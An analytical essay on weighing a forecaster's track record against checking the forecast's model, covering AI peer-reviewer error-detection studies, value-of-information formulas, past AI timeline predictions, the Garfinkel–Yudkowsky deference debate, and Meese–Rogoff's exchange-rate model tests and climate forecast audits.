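Anybody who rejects a forecaster on her record and then trusts his own reading of her model also needs a record, of the flaws he has caught and missed in other people's arguments. Lewis suggests that people who think they have found something decisive publish it and see whether competent people change their minds. If few do, it was probably weaker than it looked. He also admits that if everyone only deferred, nobody would discover anything. He therefore wants people to work out and report their own view, but to believe the one that gives proper weight to everybody else's.

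Researchers can measure d for AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, and the results vary widely. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and tested two older models with downloadable weights. The models caught 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the numbers, tables and figures. If an ordinary review found no errors, the formula would raise the fair author's chance from 60 percent to only 63. Attaching famous or obscure institutions to the papers changed neither the scores nor the number of errors caught. That is encouraging, because going easy on famous authors would count their reputation twice, once in r and again through a gentler check.

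In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues tested twelve systems on 357 planted errors. The best system on astrophysics papers caught 71 percent, and the best on machine-learning papers caught 81 percent. The weakest caught between 1 and 3 percent. Even the best system on astrophysics papers caught only 47 percent of the errors about what a cited paper had shown. The researchers planted only errors that someone could point to in the text, so the results are little evidence of how well these systems would notice a doubtful assumption, such as a growth rate that cannot last.

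The figures are higher for mathematical proofs. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, report that their system caught 89.7 percent of 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science papers, compared with 55.2 percent for a single call to the same underlying model. If a check that good found nothing, the chance that the author with the poor record is right would rise from 20 percent to 71 percent. The system still sometimes calls a correct proof wrong, and Zubeldia and colleagues found the same problem in the leading systems they tested. Somebody has to check the objections too, because when those systems reviewed papers with no planted errors, 30 percent of their mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning were false.

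Checking an argument also takes time, whereas anyone can look up a published record in minutes. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, covers a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper on average. Checking a dense proof line by line can take a person days, according to Jayaram and colleagues, and reviewers for one leading theory conference rarely check submitted proofs in full.

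### What only the model can show

A reader who checks the argument behind a forecast can find out which part is wrong, whether the error makes the forecast too high or too low, and how to fix it. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers' model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A history of inaccurate yield predictions would have been a reason to widen the range, but someone who noticed the omission would have known that the true yield was higher than predicted and could have added the lithium-7 contribution to the model.

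Sometimes an argument's conclusion still holds after its mistakes are corrected. Before physicists started up the RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, a safety analysis put the risk of its destroying the Earth by creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis drew on the fact that similar collisions happen naturally in space without destroying the stars we can see. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. Nobody would be alive to observe a world in which such a disaster had happened here, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A critic who said only that safety reports often contain mistakes would have been right about this one, but could not have discovered that the collider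 still looked safe after the correction. The correction has weaknesses too, since it depends on a complex model of how planets form.

Repairs can take a lot of work. One author who used Google's tool before a conference deadline told Jayaram and colleagues that it had found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that he and his co-authors had missed for months. They fixed it, but had to change or add seven or eight pages.

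Other faults can't be found by checking the argument. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet, so his contemporaries could have checked every line without finding the error. A track record does reflect surprises of this kind. A second argument that rests on different assumptions also protects against them, since both arguments would have to fail. Ord and colleagues praise a later collider study for doing this. Its arguments were that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they couldn't shed their electric charge, and that if even this was wrong, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter.

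### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a firm would gain $1 million by acting on the office-work forecast if the argument is sound, and lose $1 million if it is not. With r = 0.6, the firm would act even without a check, because a gain is more likely than a loss. But 40 percent of the time the argument would be unsound, and a check with d = 0.8 would catch four-fifths of those cases. On average, the check saves 0.4 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $320,000, and the firm should pay up to that much for it. In general, if L is the loss from acting on an unsound argument, a check is worth this much to someone who would otherwise act:

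(1 − r) × d × L

With r = 0.2, the firm would ignore an unchecked forecast. A clean check would raise the chance that the argument is sound to 56 percent, and then the firm would act. It would gain $1 million in the 20 percent of cases where the argument is sound, and lose $1 million in the 16 percent where a flaw slips through. The check is therefore worth $40,000. If G is the gain from acting on a sound argument, its value to someone who would otherwise do nothing is

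r × G − (1 − r)(1 − d) × L

When this is negative, even a clean result wouldn't persuade them to act, so they should not pay for the check. That would happen here if the firm used a reviewer as weak as Alharbi's models, even with the instruction to cross-check, because a clean review would leave the chance that the argument is sound at 24 percent.

A check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision, and only up to the value these formulas give. With equal stakes and d = 0.8, a check is worth most, $400,000, when the record gives the argument a 50 percent chance of being sound. For an author whose arguments are sound 99 percent of the time, it is worth only $8,000. If the record puts the chance that the argument is sound below about 17 percent, the check is worth nothing, and the firm can decline to act on the forecast without reading the model. False alarms lower these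 values. If the checker wrongly rejects one sound argument in ten, the $320,000 falls to $260,000.

These calculations assume a single reader who wants only to accept or reject a forecast. A reader who can use a corrected version gains more from checking the argument, because finding a flaw is the first step toward a better estimate. Readers can also share the work. After the blogger titotal examined the code behind AI 2027, others could check the specific faults titotal described, which takes far less time than searching the whole model.

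## Choosing which past forecasts count

A critic who judges a forecast by its record has to decide which past forecasts to compare it with. The economist who expects AI to do most office work by 2032 has published ten dated predictions about technology, and seven failed. Judged by that record, her forecast has a 30 percent chance of being right. Suppose also that twenty people predicted human-level AI by dates that have since passed, and all were wrong, while forty out of fifty forecasts that extrapolated the price of computing came close. Her forecast fits all three groups, so a critic could put its chances at 30 percent, zero or 80 percent, depending on the group chosen, without miscounting.

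### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek describes how classifying the same event in different ways can give it different probabilities. Many philosophers think this is fatal to frequentism, which defines a probability as the share of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, have versions of the same problem. A critic therefore can't avoid the problem by calling 30 percent a personal estimate, because the critic still has to choose which facts about the forecast to base the estimate on.

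Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem either. If the critic counts only forecasts by economists, then only those made with spreadsheets, then only those about office work, the class will soon contain only the forecast being judged, whose outcome isn't known yet. A wide class has plenty of outcomes, but many of them come from forecasters who made mistakes the economist has avoided. *Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post about forecasting, points out that the standard advice to start from the rate of similar events assumes somebody has already decided which events are similar. It argues that the approach starts to look like "inside-views all the way down" if that choice is subjective.

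Yudkowsky made a sharper version of this complaint in 2005, in a mailing-list discussion Hanson had started about inside and outside forecasts. He thought a real outside view meant looking up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing. People arguing about new technology instead tend to remember successful predictions or failed ones, depending on what they want to prove.

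### The early predictions that AI was near

Critics of AI forecasts often cite predictions from the 1960s. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of the originals and found that some of the famous ones are weaker examples than people think.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date the forecast to his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Taken literally, the forecast failed. But in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, dealing with customers face to face and solving some unfamiliar problems, so he may not have meant human-level AI. His 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years is a much clearer failure, and was off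 by three decades.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Someone who calls an event more probable than not may expect to be wrong almost half the time, so this miss alone is little evidence about his judgment. In 1959 he had guessed that it would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. He then guessed 1978, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine, but the forecasts were revisions of one opinion and shouldn't count as four independent failures.

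The most embarrassing quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Marvin Minsky, another founder, supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a rebuttal at the time. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was covering, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A fair critic should instead use the forecast Minsky published in 1967, which was still far too optimistic, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

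These men were not typical of their field either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. More than half gave forecasts that were too early, but only about a quarter thought that AI was near. Muehlhauser also found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The collection he studied contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Hardly any experts were promising AI within twenty years during those two decades, contrary to the common story that they have done so ever since the 1950s.

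Someone could also have doubted the early optimists without a track record to judge them by. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the time in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser had expected the report to be poor, but he concluded that Dreyfus was largely right and for roughly the right reasons.

### Counting the predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to count predictions systematically instead of relying on famous quotations. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year the author gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer of a survey.

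The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the author's expected death, which gives little support to the popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to a forecast of when AI would arrive.

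Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. The comparison seems to have used a column recording *how* each person reached a prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave reasons for a prediction could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

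Armstrong then repeated the comparison, grouping forecasters by what they worked on. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54 percent of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everybody else. The data were very limited, but the groups no longer looked alike. A critic who says that expert forecasts of AI are no different from anyone else's is relying on the mistake.

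*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a wider clean-up by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some missing predictions, and overall the list shrank from 95 entries to 65. Predictions made before 2000 still looked about as far ahead as those made after. But the six earliest, made before 1980, all looked less far ahead than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 percent of the time (0.5⁶). The optimism of the 1960s may therefore be a poor guide to how optimistic later forecasters were.

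The sample also relies heavily on a few groups of people, which cleaning up the data cannot fix. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 predictions came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original list, and MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky belonged to that circle of futurists. Searchers who knew different people might have found different forecasts.

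A count like this can mislead even when the list is complete and everyone on it is honest. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its arrival that comes due must fail, so in 2012 the success rate was bound to be zero. The same would have been true of predictions of powered flight in 1902. Someone who said in 1965 that human-level AI would not exist by 2000 was right, but critics rarely include forecasts like that. The 15 failures show that some people were too early, which doesn't establish that the next person will be. Armstrong and Sotala concluded only that people should be much more uncertain about any date for AI.

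### How failures get into the sample

A list of failed forecasts means little unless the reader knows how many forecasts the critic searched to compile it. Suppose a critic presents six failed predictions, and the reader wants to know whether the forecaster is right 90 percent of the time or only 50 percent. If the critic had picked six predictions at random, six failures would be 0.5⁶ / 0.1⁶, or about 15,600 times, as probable from the worse forecaster. But if the critic searched a hundred predictions for failures, even the better forecaster would have a 94 percent chance of having at least six. The worse one would almost certainly have at least six too, so the list is hardly evidence. If the critic had searched only twenty predictions, the same six failures would favour the worse forecaster by about 87 to one.

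Lists of successes have the same fault. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls people, including a co-founder of Anthropic, who staked their careers on AI when he thought that was a bad bet. Their choice turned out better than he had ever imagined. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI enthusiasts are always wrong, but calculating a success rate would require finding everyone who made a similar bet on a new technology, including those nobody writes about now.

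People who make bold claims also leave a more visible record than people who don't. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates for AI roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with something exciting to say are more likely to speak up. Suppose that a bold thinker publicly gives ten developments a 60 percent chance each, and four of them happen. A colleague privately gives each of them 5 percent. The bold thinker has six public failures and the colleague has none, but the bold thinker's Brier score is 0.28 and the colleague's is 0.36 (lower is better). If the bold thinker had said 90 percent each time, however, the score would have been 0.49, worse than the colleague's.

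Cautious forecasters are sometimes wrong too. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* charges that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford held bad views on when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these views decided where money went. The post invites readers to refute this, so it is an accusation rather than a finding, but it makes the same kind of argument from track record that critics usually make against less cautious forecasters.

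Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Anyone who looks back over such predictions will therefore find that all of them failed, whether the dangers were real or imaginary. For the same reason, the people who predicted that humanity would survive have a perfect record.

How much this weakens the saying that doom predictions always fail depends on what the saying is supposed to prove. Suppose there have been ten independent predictions of extinction. If none of the dangers was real, humanity would certainly survive. If each had a 10 percent chance of killing everybody, humanity would have a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten (0.9¹⁰). On the ordinary calculation, survival therefore favours the first possibility by about three to one, which leaves a 10 percent risk quite believable. If each danger had a 90 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance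 of surviving all ten would be one in ten billion, so survival is very strong evidence against predictions that extinction was nearly certain. Philosophers disagree about whether this way of calculating is right. Some would count only the cases in which somebody is left to observe the outcome, and then survival is no evidence either way.

A better approach is to check the parts of a prediction that survivors can observe. Someone might predict that a new technology will appear by 2010 and then kill everyone. If the technology doesn't appear by then, the forecast has failed, regardless of who is alive to notice. Smaller disasters, such as famines and wars, leave survivors, so people can check those forecasts whether or not they come true.

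### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

All of these difficulties came up in a dispute over Yudkowsky's record. In 2022 he was writing that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, replied with an unusually narrow critique based on that record. He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the level of risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He encouraged people to read Yudkowsky's arguments, said he was mostly not addressing them, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

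He thought the number mattered because exaggerated estimates could divert money from other dangers, frighten people and make the whole field look irrational. He gave six examples as evidence and considered the first two fairly clear.

- **Nanotechnology.** In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and expected people to misuse it and destroy the world unless superintelligent AI came first.
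- **Building AI himself.** In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- **A sudden takeoff.** In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing an AI that could then rewrite itself, without much computing power. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.
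- **Early arguments for AI risk.** Garfinkel thought these had large gaps, while Yudkowsky wrote as if they were close to decisive and recalls giving doom a probability of around 50 percent.
- **Coherence arguments.** Yudkowsky's 2016 introduction to AI risk relied on theorems about rational choice that, according to later critics, imply little about how real AI systems will behave.
- **Not owning up.** Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but as far as Garfinkel knew, he had never publicly dealt with this pattern of overconfident forecasts.

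Only the first two of these are failed forecasts in the ordinary sense. Garfinkel also expected the third to fail, and he added that Hanson had backed a project that now looks like a dead end. The fourth and fifth are judgments about the quality of an argument. A reader who hasn't studied the arguments can't grade these judgments, so they are model-based critiques that Garfinkel has included in a track record. Counting them as forecasting failures would assume part of what the two sides disagree about.

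One objection to the nanotechnology example was that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the prediction. Garfinkel had already acknowledged this, but thought the example still counted because the belief so closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one. Both times, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everybody, and he organised his working life around that belief. This is a reasonable argument for including an old failure, but it also involves choosing a reference class, and somebody who thinks people change a great deal after twenty would choose a different one.

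Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that he would eventually want to correct something. He normally disapproved of cherry-picking but hoped it was fair here, because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successful predictions.

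In reflections he posted after the discussion, Garfinkel further conceded that the post's main claim needed much more support than he had given it, because he hadn't properly weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and his role in inventing the subject. He said he should have either defended the claim or offered the post only as some evidence about reliability. He also said he would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or drop it. Years earlier, while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. For the list, he wrote down the first examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show they were representative. He still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

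### What a fuller record adds

The record also includes successes. One is unusually easy to score because both sides wrote down probabilities beforehand. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, recorded their disagreement about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, which was enough for gold, so Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one.

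If we take the two limits as their forecasts, Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. This is modest evidence, and Yudkowsky, at 16 percent, still mostly expected the opposite. Christiano had also given less than 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved it. The result also does not support Yudkowsky's older picture of a few programmers in a basement, since the systems that won gold came from two of the richest AI laboratories in the world.

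Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Garfinkel's post left out something more important than any single bet. He argued in a comment that hardly anyone besides Yudkowsky had made large, original claims about AI early enough to have a record, and that for people who break new ground, a mixed record is "the price of entry". He also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

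Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker may not give reliable probabilities. The first person to take an idea seriously may have been more perceptive than everybody else, or may just have needed less evidence. He also denied that influence proves accuracy, since Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as reliable if he had never published them. But Ngo's point does expose a gap in the critique. To say that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other researchers, we need to know how the others would have done on the same questions, which is unknown for most of them.

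### How much the discount changes

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He wanted people to correct for that but still give a lot of weight to the rest of Yudkowsky's worldview, because coherent worldviews are rare and more useful than a string of separate probabilities. He said a grant-maker can usually ignore someone being twice as confident as they should be, because other uncertainties about a grant are much larger than a factor of two.

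Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that the differences could span orders of magnitude. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. Shah put the risk from AI below 50 percent, so for him it matters in more than half of them. Shah also guessed that Yudkowsky thought he himself could cut the risk of extinction by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had better health and more help managing projects, and that everyone else in the field together could cut it by at most 0.01. Shah would have ranked the rest of the field above Yudkowsky. He had heard some of these figures second-hand, and Ngo found them implausibly extreme.

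Ngo answered with a calculation about whether to fund an organisation to improve Yudkowsky's health. He assumed its value depended mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims were right, which Yudkowsky might think 90 percent likely and Ngo thought 10 percent likely. A funder who ignored Yudkowsky would use 0.1. A funder who halved his confidence and gave the result 30 percent of the weight would use

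0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

so all this argument about deference would change the organisation's value by only a factor of about two.

Shah called this a "crazy way" to work out cost-effectiveness. By the same method, if one person gives the supporters of a deworming charity a 70 percent chance of being right and another gives them 50 percent, the charity is worth only 1.4 times as much to the first person. That leaves out how much better the charity would be than the alternative if its supporters were right. He thought one should compare the expected benefits of two actions, which could differ enormously.

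Each of them is right about some of the examples. Ngo's discounts leave Yudkowsky's unadjusted view with 15 percent of the weight (0.3 × 0.5). Suppose the other 85 percent goes to someone like Shah, who gives AI a 50 percent chance of killing everybody. The chance that preventing a pandemic matters then falls from 50 percent to about 42.5 percent, far less than a 10,000-fold drop. A view with 15 percent of the weight can't reduce a project's value by more than 15 percent, even if the project is worthless on that view.

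But a view that calls a project enormously valuable can still dominate the average. Suppose this second person expects 1 percentage point of risk reduction from the rest of the field and 0.1 from improving Yudkowsky's health, while Yudkowsky's figures are the 0.01 and 10 that Shah guessed. With the same weights, the averages are:

- Yudkowsky's health: 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 1.585 points
- the rest of the field: 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.85 × 1 = 0.8515 points

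The health project's value relative to the rest of the field rose about 19-fold, from a tenth as much to almost twice as much. A funder who used these averages would have good reason to care whether Yudkowsky's record justified a weight of 15 percent or 1 percent.

Ngo then explained that he would let each worldview recommend a plan and find a compromise between the plans, rather than average the values, so that one extreme number couldn't dominate the result. Shah thought this reasonable but said the weights still mattered, since cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the money. They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo preferred to judge how well a person's past recommendations would have worked out. Shah thought that would be the best guide if anyone could measure it, but rated it one out of ten for ease, against five for looking at what the person had believed.

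### Which uses of the record survive

Yudkowsky's record justifies discounting his near-certainty. His two clear failures were both dramatic, confident forecasts that set the date too early, and Ngo and Shah, who disagreed about nearly everything else, both thought he was overconfident. Someone who knows only that Yudkowsky puts the risk near 100 percent should therefore settle on a much lower figure. But he gave the better forecast of the Olympiad result, which is a reason not to apply the same discount to everything he says about the speed of AI progress.

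The record does not rebut his claim that AI is extremely dangerous. Nanotechnology's failure to arrive by 2010 is no evidence about whether people can control a superintelligent machine, and a reader would learn far more by finding a flaw in the argument for AI risk than from the old predictions. The failures of Simon, Good and Minsky are even less relevant. They are a reason to distrust a date that rests only on an expert's intuition, but they are weak evidence against a date that comes from a model none of them used.

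Garfinkel's comparison of Yudkowsky with other researchers remains unproven. To settle it, somebody would have to choose several of those researchers, list every dated claim they and Yudkowsky published over the same years before grading any, and grade all the claims by the same rules. It would also help to ask those who rarely published forecasts what they had privately expected, though few would remember accurately. Garfinkel said he hadn't wanted to spend the time on a thorough accounting.

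## Exchange-rate and climate models judged by their results

In *Exchange rate models of the seventies* (1983), the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff had three leading models forecast the value of the dollar one to twelve months ahead and graded them all by one rule. None of the models did better than a baseline that predicted no change. Nobody ran a comparison like this in the dispute over Yudkowsky.

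### Three models against "no change"

The models were structural, meaning that they calculated the exchange rate from its supposed economic causes. All three are versions of one equation, which Meese and Rogoff set out in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983):

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + a₄(π − π*) + a₅(T − T*) + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, so a higher s means a weaker dollar. The model's inputs are the money supply (m), output (y), short-term interest rates (r), expected long-run inflation (π) and the accumulated trade balance (T). A star marks the foreign country's figure, and u is the part of s that the model doesn't explain.

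The flexible-price model assumes that prices adjust at once, leaves out inflation and trade, and implies that higher American interest rates go with a weaker dollar. The sticky-price model lets prices adjust slowly and implies that higher rates go with a stronger dollar. The Hooper-Morton model adds the trade balance to the sticky-price model. The baseline, a random walk, sets a₁ through a₅ to zero, so its forecast for every future date is today's exchange rate.

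Meese and Rogoff tested the models on the dollar's exchange rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and a weighted average of currencies. Before each forecast, they re-estimated the coefficients from the latest data available.

An economist who uses such a model to forecast exchange rates also has to predict next year's money supply and interest rates. If the forecast fails, she can blame those predictions instead of the model. Meese and Rogoff removed this excuse by giving the models the true later values of their inputs, which nobody could have known at the time. The models still did no better than assuming the exchange rate would stay the same.

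Meese and Rogoff point out that a forecaster who knows the true values of a model's inputs can do worse than one who doesn't, if the unexplained part of the exchange rate tends to move against those inputs. But a model with this problem is leaving out something large, so the possibility is a weak defense of the model.

The models could also have failed because a few years of data gave poor estimates of the coefficients. The companion study tested this by instead using 1,140 combinations of plausible coefficients, drawn from economic theory and earlier research, across the three models. At horizons under twelve months, none of the combinations predicted the pound, the mark or the yen better than a forecast of "no change".

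Some combinations did beat the baseline at horizons of one to three years. At three years, the errors of the best sticky-price and Hooper-Morton versions were about 50 percent smaller than the baseline's, and those of the best flexible-price version were about 30 percent smaller. Meese and Rogoff warned against giving these results much weight, because they had picked the winners after seeing the results and the best coefficients kept changing from one horizon to the next. Their data covered 100 months, from March 1973 to June 1981, which is only long enough for two separate three-year periods. When the sticky-price model was used to forecast its own inputs, more than 90 percent of its combinations failed to beat the baseline for the pound or the yen at any horizon.

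In *Was It Real?* (1985), Meese and Rogoff used a new test that allows for overlap between long-range forecasts. Their main result held, although the models did "somewhat less badly" in the Reagan years. Economists later found some evidence for better forecasts, but well into the 2000s no model consistently beat a forecast of "no change" one month to one year ahead. Newer models, including some that used differences in productivity, became popular with policymakers and financial firms before anyone had tested them as thoroughly as the older ones.

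### Why the record was enough

Meese and Rogoff could check forecasts for several currencies against new outcomes every month. The forecasts weren't fully independent, because every rate involved the dollar, and a twelve-month forecast made in May covers mostly the same period as one made in June. But the one-month forecasts don't overlap, and the models failed on those too.

The baseline was also fair, because anyone who knew the current exchange rate could have used it. The task stayed the same from month to month even though the economy changed, and the usual equations for how much money Americans hold had been failing since about 1974. But anyone who forecasts currencies has to cope with such changes, and Meese and Rogoff re-estimated the models for each forecast so that they could adjust.

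They claimed only that the models did not forecast well. Showing that interest rates or money supplies have no effect on currencies would have needed a different kind of evidence. An investor considering trading on one of these models would not need to examine it further.

Even after Meese and Rogoff had ruled out bad inputs and bad coefficient estimates, they could not tell from the scores which assumption was wrong, so economists did not know what to repair in the models. They suspected unstable demand for money, changing rewards for holding risky currencies, poor measures of expected inflation, and shifts in the long-run real exchange rate. To see whether American money demand alone was to blame, they tried the sticky-price model on exchange rates that left out the dollar. The results were no better for the pound against the mark or the yen. For the yen against the mark, the best version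 matched the baseline at six months. They did not identify a single main cause.

### Auditing a procedure

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who counted AI predictions with Sotala) attacked climate forecasts in another way. In *Global Warming* (2007), they examined a chapter on climate models in that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research. They compared the procedures it described with 140 principles of good forecasting, such as "keep forecasting methods simple" and "be conservative in situations of high uncertainty". Forty specialists had drawn up the principles from research in many fields, including economics, medicine and weather. By Green and Armstrong's own count, 31 of the 140 had strong empirical support.

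The next year Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008), in *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, used the same list on two US Geological Survey reports, one by Amstrup's team and one by Hunter's. The government had commissioned them to help decide whether to list polar bears as a threatened species. The three audits came out as follows:

| | IPCC chapter | Amstrup report | Hunter report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant principles | 127 | 116 | 105 |
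| Clearly violated | 60 | 41 | 61 |
| Apparently violated | 12 | 32 | 19 |
| Too little information | 38 | 26 | 15 |
| Properly applied | 17 | 17 | 10 |

The auditors reported that the forecasters had properly applied 13, 15 and 10 percent of the relevant principles. Those figures include principles the auditors couldn't rate, counting them as not applied. Excluding them raises the figures to 19, 19 and 11 percent, which are still low.

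These numbers come from comparing a written description of a method with a list of good practices, so they don't measure how accurate a forecast was. Meese and Rogoff, by contrast, compared predictions with outcomes. Methods that depart from good practice may well produce less accurate forecasts, but somebody has to show that they do, and that the connection holds for the kind of forecast being audited.

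Three decades earlier, in *Econometric Forecasting and the Science Court* (1978), Armstrong had tallied published comparisons between statistical models of the economy and other methods of short-range forecasting. Each entry recorded which method had come closer to what happened. The models won seven, drew three and lost eight. The tally also involved judgment, and one economist disputed how Armstrong's coders had classified his own study.

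The audits have other weaknesses. Armstrong and colleagues admit that many of the ratings were subjective. Some principles overlap. The IPCC chapter was marked down for not selecting simple methods and again for not keeping methods simple, so its 72 violations are not 72 separate faults. Each auditor took many hours to read that chapter but only about an hour to rate it. Green and Armstrong invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published.

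Green and Armstrong concluded that a forecast of no change would be better than the IPCC's. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected in a post on the blog RealClimate, *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), that they were arguing the projections must be wrong because they are not "scientific forecasts". This is a little unfair, since Green and Armstrong wrote that they did not necessarily expect the climate to stay the same. They claimed only that nobody knew enough to make useful long-term forecasts. That claim only undercuts the IPCC's projections. Their conclusion that "no change" would be more accurate is a claim about results, which an audit of procedure can't establish.

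Their most useful complaint was that the chapter gave no evidence of how accurate the models' long-term forecasts had been on data the modellers hadn't already seen. This was a request for a track record, and anyone could agree with it without accepting the other 139 principles.

### The polar bear dispute

Some of the polar bear audit's criticisms concern the models themselves and do not depend on the list. These are more informative than the totals. Hunter's team used only five years of data to estimate how bear survival depends on sea ice. Amstrup's team predicted the loss of two-thirds of the world's polar bears by mid-century, but one of its own models gave an average decline of 17 percent by 2050. The auditors believed that the larger figure was derived informally from a second model, which relied on a single expert's judgment.

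The auditors expected the bear population to increase modestly in the near future, because limits on hunting had already helped it grow, and recommended assuming no trend in the long run. They did not build a rival model of bears and ice.

Members of both teams replied in the same journal. In *Rebuttal of "Polar Bear Population Forecasts"*, Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues (2009) called every claim in the audit mistaken or misleading. They argued that the supposed violations were incorrect or came from misunderstandings of the Arctic, polar bear biology or statistics, and that the principles were "too ambiguous and subjective" for auditing science. The auditors' admission about subjective ratings supports this last point.

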